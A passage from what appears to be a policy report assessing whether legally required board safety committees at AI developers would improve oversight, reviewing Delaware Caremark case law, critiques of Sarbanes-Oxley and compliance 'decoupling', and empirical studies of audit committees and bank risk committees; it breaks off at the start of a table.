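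The Caremark directors easily passed the legal test for board oversight. The company had an internal audit plan and a guide to lawful contracts that lawyers usually reviewed every year. In February 1993 the board's ethics committee reviewed a report from the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. According to a later indictment, Caremark was still paying a Minneapolis doctor that year, as part of more than $1.1 million in payments that began in 1986. Chancellor William Allen concluded that if the directors did not know the specifics of the conduct that led to indictment, "they cannot be faulted".

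The binding settlement required the board to keep a compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year. Allen considered the settlement's benefits "very modest" because the board already had a working committee.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach their duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and consciously ignore it.

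*Marchand v. Barnhill* was a rare case of the first kind. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, and managers did not tell the board about any of them. In September 2014 the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". They met again on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas officials had reported positive tests to the company, but did not discuss listeria. Blue Bell issued its first recall four days later.

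The directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits. Strine held that these arrangements were not enough because they informed management and not the board. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own system for hearing about it. That system could include a committee, regular meeting time for food safety, or a rule that managers must pass important reports to the board, and directors have wide discretion over its design.

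A food safety committee at Blue Bell might have saved lives if it had demanded the test results, but it would also have made the shareholders' lawsuit much harder to win. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose these cases because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. The court does not judge afterwards how effective the system was. General Motors shareholders lost such a case, even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, because GM had a system for reporting risks to its board.

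Minutes can also expose directors to liability, because committee members can't plead ignorance once the record shows they received a warning. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* describes *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which a vehicle parts maker's audit committee received warnings from auditors for years without acting, and the court refused to accept the mere appearance of oversight as a defence. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) describes board records as both the plaintiff's main evidence and the company's main defence. Careful directors therefore have a reason to ask for test results and act on them, though nervous directors may prefer not to receive bad news in writing.

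No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Model safety looks "mission critical" at a company whose main product is a powerful model. But Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. They dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. Stanford Law School argues that legal duties such as those in SB 53 would strengthen a claim about AI.

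For now, liability probably adds little to W. Shareholders must plead "fairly extreme facts" even to reach trial, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), which discusses a ruling that favoured Boeing's directors. The Blue Bell case did reach trial, but after the trial ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as highly probable. When companies settle, insurers often pay, as they did under the $190 million deal that ended a suit against Meta's directors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

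The threat of shareholder lawsuits may also be shrinking. The Blue Bell shareholder relied on internal company records. *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that a 2025 Delaware law, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in February 2026, narrowed access to some records of this kind. Companies can also move to another state. Sidley (2026) reports that a federal court enforced a Texas rule under which shareholders need 3% of a company's stock to bring such a suit. At a company worth $500 billion, that is $15 billion of stock.

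Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* points out that directors who meet the rules on audit committees can reasonably expect that no court will find an "utter failure" of oversight. AI has no such baseline. A law that created one without specifying what the committee must see would protect directors from lawsuits but might not make anyone else safer.

### Reform without evidence

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known case against the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law behind today's audit committee rules. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) argues that research available to Congress at the time showed the act's governance provisions to be ill-conceived. It reports that no study had linked the independence of audit committees to company performance, and argues that Congress acted because the political climate after the accounting scandals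 demanded a response. Romano wanted the provisions to be optional and advised other countries to avoid the same "policy blunder" (Romano, 2004).

After a serious AI accident, legislators would want to act quickly, and they could easily settle on requiring a board committee because it is familiar and easy to enact and announce. They would have even less evidence than Congress had when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, since no country has required AI developers to have such a committee.

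Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the act appeared to have improved corporate governance, but conceded that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions were worth their cost. A better reply for AI is that Romano asked whether the rules helped investors, whereas a safety committee is meant to protect people outside the company and could do so even if it reduced profits. This answers the objection about performance, but it is not evidence that a committee would protect anyone. A legislature that took Romano seriously could pass the rule before an accident rather than after one, and have it expire unless later evidence supported it.

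### Committees for show

Sociologists have a more general reason for doubt. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. Because these structures may not suit the actual work, organisations "decouple" the two and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. A developer's safety committee could easily become decoupled in this way, with regulators assuming that the directors were checking the models and the directors assuming that the safety team was.

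The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so many created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures as visible signs of compliance. In later work, she and her colleagues found that courts had come to treat such structures as evidence that employers were obeying the law, without looking hard at whether they worked.

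*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) explains why companies might deliberately set up compliance programmes that change nothing. Many areas of American law reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" programme. Courts have little information about which programmes are effective, so a company can get the legal benefit from a cheap, ineffective one. Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes deter misconduct. Caremark claims have the same weakness, because a court can see that a committee exists far more easily than it can see what the committee does.

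Zhu thinks decoupling fits the record of safety frameworks, because developers announce what they add more readily than what they loosen. But Zhu does not infer intent, and the people who write the announcements may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

These theories count just as strongly against voluntary committees. A company that set one up to impress outsiders can dissolve it when they stop paying attention, but it must keep a required one. Not all required structures become empty, either. The sociologists Garry Gray and Susan Silbey observed safety practices at several sites and found that people inside an organisation saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how steady their contact with the regulator was. Lawmakers can influence some of these factors by setting who must sit on a committee and how often it must deal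 with a regulator. They can also give credit for what a committee did, such as examining a particular test result before a launch, rather than for its existence.

### Cost, delay and lost flexibility

The direct cost of a committee is small. Even if its directors and a few expert staff cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue at the smallest company the state laws treat as large, and a tiny fraction at the leading developers.

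Excessive caution could be a much larger drawback of compulsory committees. Peter Wallison, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Blame Sarbanes-Oxley* (2003), complained that the act had moved power from managers to independent directors, who work part-time and know the business less well. He thought their unfamiliarity made them cautious, and that companies might invest less as a result. The same concern applies to AI developers, since few outside directors can interpret a test of biological capabilities. Directors also have a personal reason to prefer delay, because they will be widely blamed if they approve a disastrous launch, but hardly anyone will blame them for holding back a useful model for two months.

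But the requirement is meant to produce some caution, because managers take little account of harm to others. AI developers' directors also have reasons to be less cautious, since shareholders usually elect them and they may own stock. A law could limit the committee's role to models that cross a danger threshold, leaving managers free to launch everything else.

A rule that binds every developer might also reduce the cost of delay. If much of the $100 million in the example is business that rivals would take, a developer would lose less of it if those rivals also had to hold back dangerous models. The effect would be limited, because a rival whose model passed its tests could launch at once, and developers in other countries might face no such rule.

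Flexibility is harder to preserve because developers revise their frameworks as they learn which tests work, and a statute that fixed the tests or the committee's procedures could be out of date within a year. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring companies to have a committee and give it access to information, while letting them choose the tests, much as Delaware courts let directors design their own reporting systems. But the more a law leaves to the company, the more easily the company can comply without real oversight. A rule requiring the committee to see the raw results before a launch, and to record its reasons if it lets the launch go ahead, would go out of date slowly and still be hard to satisfy with a committee that existed in name only.

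## Statistical studies of audit committees

Accounting researchers have compared audit committees across thousands of companies since the 1990s, mostly in the United States. Their studies are probably the largest body of evidence on any legally required board committee. Companies with independent audit committees tend to publish somewhat more reliable accounts. The results were more mixed when regulators made other companies adopt such committees. Two studies found a benefit only at companies that outsiders could easily learn about.

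### Measuring unreliable accounts

Most of these studies look at accruals, which are amounts counted in a company's profit before or after the cash changes hands. A company that ships $10 million of goods in December and gets paid in February records the sale in December. Managers have to estimate some accruals, such as how much customers will fail to pay, so they can raise or lower the year's profit without clearly breaking a rule. Accountants call this earnings management.

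Outsiders can't see which estimates are honest. Researchers therefore predict what a company's accruals should be and treat the difference from the actual figure, the "abnormal accruals", as a sign of manipulation. A common method, the Jones model, uses this equation:

expected accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property, plant and equipment)

Researchers often estimate a, b and c from companies in the same industry and year. In Klein's (2000) draft of *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, a was close to zero, b averaged 0.03 and c averaged −0.08. c is negative because buildings and machines lose value every year, which lowers profit without using cash. For a company with $1 billion of assets and $1 billion of plant at its original cost, whose sales rose by $200 million, the model predicts accruals of about −$74 million. If the actual figure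 is −$34 million, abnormal accruals are $40 million, or 4% of assets.

Among the large American companies in Klein's sample, the median size of abnormal accruals was about 4% of assets, while profits averaged only 6%. The typical large company was probably not inventing or hiding an amount equal to two-thirds of its profit. Much of what the model classifies as abnormal must be ordinary business that it failed to predict. With this much noise, a study can easily miss a real effect.

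Other studies count restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement is much clearer evidence of an error, but restatements are rare, and errors that nobody catches never lead to one. A strict new committee might even cause a restatement by finding an old mistake.

### Companies that chose their committees

Klein's draft covers 687 S&P 500 companies that held annual meetings between July 1991 and June 1993. After allowing for company size, debt and past losses, abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies where outside directors held a majority of audit committee seats. Committees made up entirely of outside directors, which the exchanges had just begun to require when Klein wrote the draft, had no detectable advantage over the rest.

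The majority result is sensitive to the choice of threshold. In a simpler version of the test, the effect was no longer statistically significant when Klein moved the threshold from 50% to 40% or 60%. A majority can outvote the insiders, so a jump at 50% is possible, but a real jump would probably still be partly detectable at 60%. Klein's published version (2002) adds somewhat better evidence because it follows companies over time. Abnormal accruals rose by a large amount when audit committees or boards became less independent. However, a company's troubles might cause it both to lose independent directors and to start manipulating its accounts.

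Klein's draft also found that abnormal accruals were about 60% smaller at companies whose audit committee included an outside director with at least 5% of the shares. Only about 12 companies had such a director, so the estimate is rough. A large shareholder has good reason to want accurate accounts, but not necessarily to delay a profitable AI model.

*Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) matched each of 88 companies that had corrected their annual results between 1991 and 1999, without any allegation of fraud, with a company of similar size in the same industry and on the same exchange. The restating companies were less likely to have a fully independent audit committee, an active one, or one with a financial expert. Having at least three members made no clear difference, although *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality*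 found fewer restatements at companies with larger committees.

Investors also seem to value expertise. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, compared actual with expected share price movements in the three days around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had a background in accounting, but not when the member had more general financial experience, such as running a company. Even for accountants, prices rose only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong, perhaps because an expert needs a board that will listen. A smaller study of 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, also found that prices rose when companies appointed financial experts.

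These price studies are a poor guide to safety, because appointing a director likely to hold back dangerous models might well lower an AI developer's share price.

The evidence for full independence is weaker than the evidence for expertise. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* counts sixteen studies of fully independent committees, of which ten found no benefit, one gave inconsistent results and five found a benefit. Romano considers three of those five unreliable and suggests that the other two could be false positives. If full independence had no effect, sixteen tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about one false positive on average. Chance could therefore explain two positive results, but five would be hard to explain that way, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether Romano was right to dismiss the other three. A count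 of this kind also gives a small study that could have missed the effect the same weight as a large one.

Later reviews were more favorable to audit committees. Jean Bédard and Yves Gendron's 2010 review found that studies linked better results to a committee's independence and expertise more often than to its size or number of meetings. A 2008 meta-analysis of earlier studies by Bradley Pomeroy and Daniel Thornton found that independent committees did more for the quality of the outside audit than for accruals or restatements. *Audit Committee Chair Characteristics and Real Earnings Management* (Thiruvadi, Thiruvadi and Carter, 2021) found less real earnings management at companies whose committee chair had worked as an auditor. Real earnings management means changing a company's actual operations to flatter its results, for instance by cutting research spending just before the year ends.

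### Why comparing companies can mislead

Selection bias weakens all of these studies. Companies chose their own committees, and careful companies may both choose good committees and keep good accounts. The table shows 200 invented companies whose committees have no effect. In a given period, 2% of the 100 careful companies and 6% of the 100 careless ones restate their accounts.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Share that restate |
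|---|---|---|---|
| Have an independent committee | 80 | 20 | 2.8% |
| Have none | 20 | 80 | 5.2% |

A researcher who could not tell which companies were careful would conclude that committees cut restatements almost in half. If a legislature then required the other 100 companies to set up committees, their restatement rate would stay at 5.2%.

The bias can also make committees look worse than they are, because a company may appoint independent directors after a scandal to win back trust. Researchers adjust for things they can measure, such as size and debt, but nobody has a good measure of how careful a company's managers are. The same problem would affect any comparison of AI developers. If those with strong safety committees had fewer incidents, their founders' caution might explain both the committees and the lower number of incidents.

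### Companies that had to change

A new rule helps with this problem because it takes away the choice. Some companies already comply when the rule takes effect and others must change, so researchers can compare how the two groups' accounts change over the same years. Suppose restatements rise from 2% to 5% among companies that already complied, and from 3% to 5% among those that had to change. The increases are three and two percentage points, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of one point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the rule both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount.

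The method is also better for studying the effect of a requirement, because it measures progress at the companies that would not have acted voluntarily, and those are the only companies a requirement changes.

In December 1999 the SEC approved exchange rules that required audit committees to have at least three members, all of them independent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later made these standards federal law. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, studied 1,122 non-financial companies and found that 41% met both standards in 1998 and 67% did by 2002. Most of those that changed seem to have recruited new independent directors instead of just moving existing ones onto the committee. About 2% of companies, including Apple and Costco, openly used an exemption to keep a non-independent member, citing that person's experience.

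Kim and Klein first looked at share prices on eight dates when news about the rule came out. Shares of companies that had to change did no better than the rest, even at companies with a record of poor accounts. They should have done better if investors had expected the rule to improve badly run companies. Shares of companies with only two independent directors on the whole board did slightly worse, perhaps because those companies would have to find and pay a third.

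The second test compared 920 companies in the year before the plans became public and the year after the compliance deadline. Restatements, fraudulent restatements and abnormal accruals developed in much the same way whether or not a company had been forced to change.

This study is the most direct evidence against compulsion, but it has limits. Only about 1.2% of the companies, roughly 13, had announced a restatement between 1996 and 1998, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. The later year included the Enron scandal, which may have frightened every company into taking more care. Above all, the average audit committee was already 81% independent in 1998, so the rule moved companies from mostly independent committees to fully independent ones. Many AI developers, by contrast, would be setting up a committee for the first time.

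Evidence on whether having an audit committee at all makes a difference is older and more limited. Klein's draft describes three studies. The first found that 96 companies the SEC had pursued for manipulating earnings were less likely to have a committee. The second examined 41 corrected errors and found that companies with committees overstated their profits less often. The third examined 75 companies accused of fraud and found no significant difference. In all three, companies had some say in whether to have a committee, so selection bias may have affected the results.

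*The Triangular Relationship Between Audit Committee Characteristics, Audit Input and Financial Reporting Quality* reached a more favourable result when it examined the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Restatements fell more at companies that had to change the size, independence or expertise of their committees than at companies that already complied. The companies that had to change also spent more on their outside audits, but this did not explain the fall in restatements, which suggests that the committees themselves were catching or deterring errors. However, the act made many other changes at the same time, such as requiring chief executives to certify the accounts, which may also have helped companies with weak committees the most.

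Simple comparisons of all companies before and after the act can't settle the matter. Wang, Sheu and Chung (2011), in *Corporate governance reform and earnings management*, found smaller abnormal accruals afterwards, but no sign that the act had restrained companies from inflating profits, the abuse that prompted it. In *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees, and Earnings Management*, the independence and expertise of committee members made no difference before or after the act.

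### Directors need information

Two studies of mandatory reforms help explain why the results vary. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2015), in *Does increased board independence reduce earnings management?*, examined rules that required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. The sample was 1,587 companies between 2000 and 2005, according to SMU's *Enhanced board independence reduces earnings management* (2014). On average, companies that had to add independent directors did not reduce earnings management significantly more than others. But companies did reduce it significantly where outsiders could easily obtain information about them, for example because many financial analysts followed them. Chen and colleagues found much the same for audit committees. *Regulatory Reforms on Independent Directors and Earnings Management of Listed Firms in Thailand*, a study of 305 Thai companies between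 2007 and 2011, found the same pattern.

Independent directors may be of little use at secretive companies, where they are most needed, but such companies can become less secretive. In *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014) studied how 1,849 companies responded to the exchanges' 2003 rules on independent boards. Their main measure of transparency was based on the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. Part of that gap protects traders against dealing with someone who knows more than they do, and that part shrinks when a company shares more information.

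When companies were forced to raise the share of independent directors on their boards, a typical increase of 18 percentage points reduced this part of the gap by about 6%. The reduction was larger at companies that also had to make their audit committees more independent, and at companies that added new directors instead of removing insiders. Some of the improvement came before the new directors arrived, perhaps because good candidates would not join a board that was kept uninformed.

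Powerful managers could resist. Where insiders owned a lot of the shares, or many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive, the company's profit forecasts became less precise after the change. Several AI developers have founders with this kind of power, so a law that only required these companies to appoint independent directors might not get those directors much information.

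Rules do at least change how committees spend their time. Audit committees met more than twice as often after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007), a study of the market for directors that drew on more than 8,000 public companies. Premiums for insuring directors and officers also more than doubled. The act only required companies to disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert and explain if it did not. Even so, the share of S&P 500 boards naming at least one rose from 21% to 91% in a year, according to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005). Some of that increase probably came from relabelling existing directors, since just over half of the experts who were new to audit committees already sat on the board.

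Suitable directors can also be scarce. *The effects of board independence on busy directors and firm value* found that when Sweden required boards to have independent majorities, the companies that had to change ended up with more directors who held several other board seats, and these companies' market value fell relative to their assets. The shortage could be worse in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models work for, invest in or advise a developer.

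### Internal audit

Fewer studies cover internal audit because companies rarely publish anything about it. In 2009, Douglas Prawitt, Jason Smith and David Wood studied it using confidential survey data that companies had given to the Institute of Internal Auditors. They scored each company's internal audit unit on staff experience, professional certificates, training, budget, how much of its work concerned the accounts, and whether it reported to the audit committee. Companies with higher-scoring units had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to only just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can indicate that managers have adjusted the figures to hit a target.

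In 2015 Matthew Ege used similar data to study serious misconduct by managers, such as fraud and bribery, and found less of it at companies with better internal audit. That is closer to the worry that managers at AI developers might ignore their own safety rules. But both studies compare companies that chose how much to spend on internal audit, so they have the same selection problem as the early work on committees.

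### From accounts to model safety

The finding about information probably applies to AI developers too. Directors who struggle to check a secretive company's accounts would struggle at least as much with its safety tests, which few outsiders see. An audit committee also has an outside firm that examines the accounts every year. A safety committee at an AI developer would have no equivalent unless the company hired one or a law like Illinois's provided for one.

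Accounts have two other advantages. They follow detailed standards, so a director can ask whether a sale belongs in this year or the next and expect an answer. No comparable standard sets how much help a model may give to someone trying to grow a pathogen. Accounts also follow a fixed calendar, with quarterly reports and a yearly audit, while a developer may finish a model and want to launch it within weeks.

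The third advantage is that accounting errors often come to light. Customers fail to pay, cash runs out, and the company has to restate its accounts, so directors can learn from mistakes and researchers can count them. Directors may even see trouble coming, since *More than solely reactive* found that audit committee members at companies with misstated accounts were unusually likely to leave before the problem became public. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, may cause no harm for years because nobody misuses it, and a committee that approved it without proper scrutiny will look as good as one that examined it properly.

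Researchers could not find out which committees work by comparing how often disasters occur, because disasters would be too rare. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and a good committee cuts that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need data from about 4,700 company-years with committees and as many without. With 15 developers, collecting that data would take more than 600 years.

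Researchers would have to count smaller failures instead, such as launches that went ahead before a promised test was finished, or dangerous abilities that the developer missed and outside testers later found. Illinois's audits could supply some of these data from 2028. Like restatements, these counts would be flawed because a careful committee would find more failures than a careless one. Researchers could reduce that flaw by giving outside testers the same access to every developer's models, so that the count did not depend on how hard each company looked.

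## Statistical studies of risk committees at banks

American law has required large banks to have risk committees since the financial crisis of 2007–08, so banks offer the closest existing test of whether compulsory risk oversight works. Banks with strong risk management before the crisis came through it better. But banks that set up a committee only because the law required it did not become measurably safer. One possible reason is that if a committee's job is to keep risk at the level the board has chosen, it can do that job well without lowering risk.

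### The Dodd-Frank requirement

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, required a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets. (A bank holding company owns one or more banks and is called a "bank" below.) The Federal Reserve issued its final rule in March 2014. Banks with $50 billion or more had to comply by January 2015 and also appoint a chief risk officer, while smaller ones had until July 2015 and needed only the committee, as Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues explain in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019).

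In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion in assets, so a bank with $30 billion could abolish its committee. The same law freed banks with $50 billion to $100 billion from Dodd-Frank's other enhanced rules but kept this one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that 54% of listed banks with less than $10 billion had a risk committee in 2018, though the mandate had never covered them.

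The Federal Reserve's rule places fairly few requirements on committee members. The chair must meet the stock market's definition of an independent director, and may not have worked for the bank in the past three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer there in that time. Only the chair has to pass these tests, and only one member has to be experienced, so a committee of five could comply with the chair as its only qualified outsider. The rule is stricter about the chief risk officer, whose pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of the bank's risks. A similar rule for AI developers would presumably prohibit paying that officer a bonus for launching on time.

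The act's stated aim was to protect the public by preventing or mitigating risks to the country's financial stability (U.S. Code, *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, 2017). But it required risk committees only at banks with publicly traded shares, although the Federal Reserve's current rule also covers unlisted banks. Stulz and colleagues interpret this limit as a sign that Congress saw the lack of a committee mainly as a failure towards shareholders. This matters because shareholders and the public may want a bank to take different amounts of risk.

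### Risk management before the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with stronger risk management fared better in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed American banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and scored each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009.

The score combines six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that handled risk: whether any of its independent members had worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the measures using principal component analysis, which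 gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The main risk measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. A bank that scored one standard deviation above the average, ahead of roughly five-sixths of the others, had tail risk about 11% lower. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's own score was followed by a fall of about 13% in its tail risk the next year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across all banks and years, so a fall of that size from the average would bring it to about 4.1%.

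Individual banks' scores mostly fit this pattern. Wells Fargo had the highest score before the crisis, at 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase had 1.18. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, had 0.48. Corus Bankshares, whose bank failed in 2009, had the lowest score, 0.14. But Wachovia, which nearly collapsed in 2008, had 0.83, well above the average of about 0.67.

Cautious banks may choose both strong risk managers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks with large losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had lower scores in the years that followed and did not raise them faster than other banks, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. To test whether caution alone explained the link between higher scores and lower tail risk, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk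 management between 1998 and 2000. The link remained. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

The most relevant test for a law about committees is in an appendix to Ellul and Yerramilli's paper, where they separated the risk officer from the committee. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits with a better-paid officer. Over the longer period, the committee measure had no significant link with tail risk. The officer's pay did, but the link was no longer significant when they compared each bank with itself over time. These results don't show whether having a committee is better than having none, because every bank had one under their definition, which counted any board committee that dealt with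 risk, including combined audit and risk committees.

Other early studies, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues review, reached different conclusions. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that bank shares did better in the crisis where the chief risk officer reported to the board, but having a risk committee made no difference. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks took on more risk through derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be less careful afterwards. Executives at an AI developer might likewise feel freer to be less careful if the company has a distinguished safety committee.

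### Banks that the law forced to act

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the mandate as an experiment. They started with 52 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets both when the act passed and in mid-2014. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee in 2010 and 14 did not. They used difference-in-differences to compare how risk changed in the two groups between the years up to 2010 and the years after each bank complied, ending in 2015. Their main measure of risk was the standard deviation of daily share returns, which shows how much a bank's share price varies from day to day.

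| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 banks that already had a committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| 14 banks that had to set one up | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |

Risk fell in both groups as the crisis passed, but by 0.4 points less at the banks that had to set up a committee. After Balasubramanyan and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, profits and funding, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

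The crisis had hit the 38 banks harder, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. This is a problem because the method assumes that the two groups' risk would otherwise have moved in parallel. But when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. The act's other rules could still hide a benefit. Banks that already had committees tended to be larger, and the act's stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, weighed more heavily on larger banks. If those tests made the 38 banks safer, the 14 would look worse by comparison even if their new committees were helping.

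A second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, assuming they are alike except for the mandate. It also showed no effect. But to get enough data, the researchers had to include banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, which are not very alike, and they still had only about 70 yearly observations.

The final version of the study extends the data to 2018 and reports 120 variations of these tests. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), 3% showed a significant reduction in risk from the mandates, 14% a significant increase, and 83% no significant effect. If the mandates did nothing, about 2.5% of tests would show a significant effect in each direction by chance, at the usual 5% significance level, so the 3% is no evidence of a benefit. The 14%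 is higher than chance would produce, but the tests reuse the same few banks, so one unusual bank could affect many of them.

The 2019 version contained one favourable result. The credit rating company Moody's estimates each bank's chance of defaulting within a year, and the median was about 0.4%. At banks that had to set up a committee meeting the main requirements, this chance fell by about 0.2 percentage points more than at the others. The reduction was still about 0.2 points without the crisis years, and clearly significant when the researchers counted any risk committee, although the paper's conclusion says the effect disappears once those years are left out. The effect did not show up in the comparison around the $10 billion line, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to call the mandate useless.

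With only 14 banks in the key group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. For committees that met the main requirements, a rough calculation from the published estimates gives a 95% range for the effect on tail risk from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The reductions that Ellul and Yerramilli found, of 5% to 13% depending on the method, are well within that range. The evidence on chief risk officers is weaker still. Share price volatility fell less at banks that had to appoint one than at banks that already had one, but only four banks had to, and the difference disappeared when the crisis years were excluded.

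Balasubramanyan and colleagues also could not tell from public documents whether a committee's members understood risk management, although the rule required it. They could check whether a committee existed, had an independent chair and met every quarter. Regulators of AI developers would find the same things easiest to check.

### Volunteers and conscripts

The risk committee mandate may have had little effect because the banks that would benefit most from a committee already had one. Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) offers this as one explanation, and Stulz and colleagues develop it into a theory.

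In theory, whether a bank needs a separate risk committee depends on what its board needs to know. At a bank that mostly lends to households and small firms, the accounts show fairly well how the loans are doing, and the audit committee already checks the accounts. A bank that trades derivatives also needs forecasts of what it could lose, and there is no standard rulebook for making them. Checking those forecasts takes time and specialist knowledge, which makes a separate committee worth having, although directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk. The theory therefore predicts that large, complex banks will set up risk committees voluntarily, especially if they have little capital to absorb losses.

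In 2006, four years before the mandate, 24 of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. Larger and more complex banks were more likely to have one, as were banks with less capital. In the fullest version of the analysis, banks were less likely to have one if more of their directors had joined under the current chief executive. Some chief executives may have used their influence to avoid having a committee, which a requirement is meant to prevent.

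Stulz and colleagues compared banks that set up a committee before 2010 with those that did so later, using data from 2003 to 2018. The later group showed no significant change in risk or performance. The earlier group had lower tail risk, but its share prices were more volatile overall and its returns were lower, so the evidence that voluntary committees made banks safer is mixed.

Expertise made more of a difference. Stulz and colleagues counted committee members as experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a business or finance degree. Among banks that had formed a committee voluntarily, an increase in experts from none to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets. That is a large change, because bad loans averaged only 0.5% of assets in 2006 at banks with a committee. Among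 banks that formed one after the mandate, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, which together suggest more risk-taking.

These comparisons have selection bias, and they separate forced committees from voluntary ones only roughly. Stulz and colleagues treated every committee that began in 2010 or later as forced, though some of those banks might have set one up anyway.

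Stulz and colleagues' results for the crisis conflict with those of Ellul and Yerramilli. Among large banks, neither having a risk committee in 2006 nor having experts on it was associated with lower risk in 2007 and 2008. The two studies measure committees differently, and Stulz and colleagues had only 77 observations for those years. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to argue that more or better committees would have softened the crisis.

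### Controlling risk and reducing it

Most of these studies treat a fall in risk as the sign of a successful committee. Stulz and colleagues think this is a mistake, because banks make money by taking risks and the board decides how much to take. A good committee makes sure managers take that amount, which can mean more risk as well as less.

Suppose two banks measure risk by how much they would lose in a very bad year, and both boards have chosen a level of $5 billion. At Bank A, traders have built up positions hidden from the board. At Bank B, managers turn down good loans because they prefer an easy job. Each bank then sets up a risk committee that works perfectly.

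| Possible loss ($ billion) | Board's target | Before the committee | After |
|---|---|---|---|
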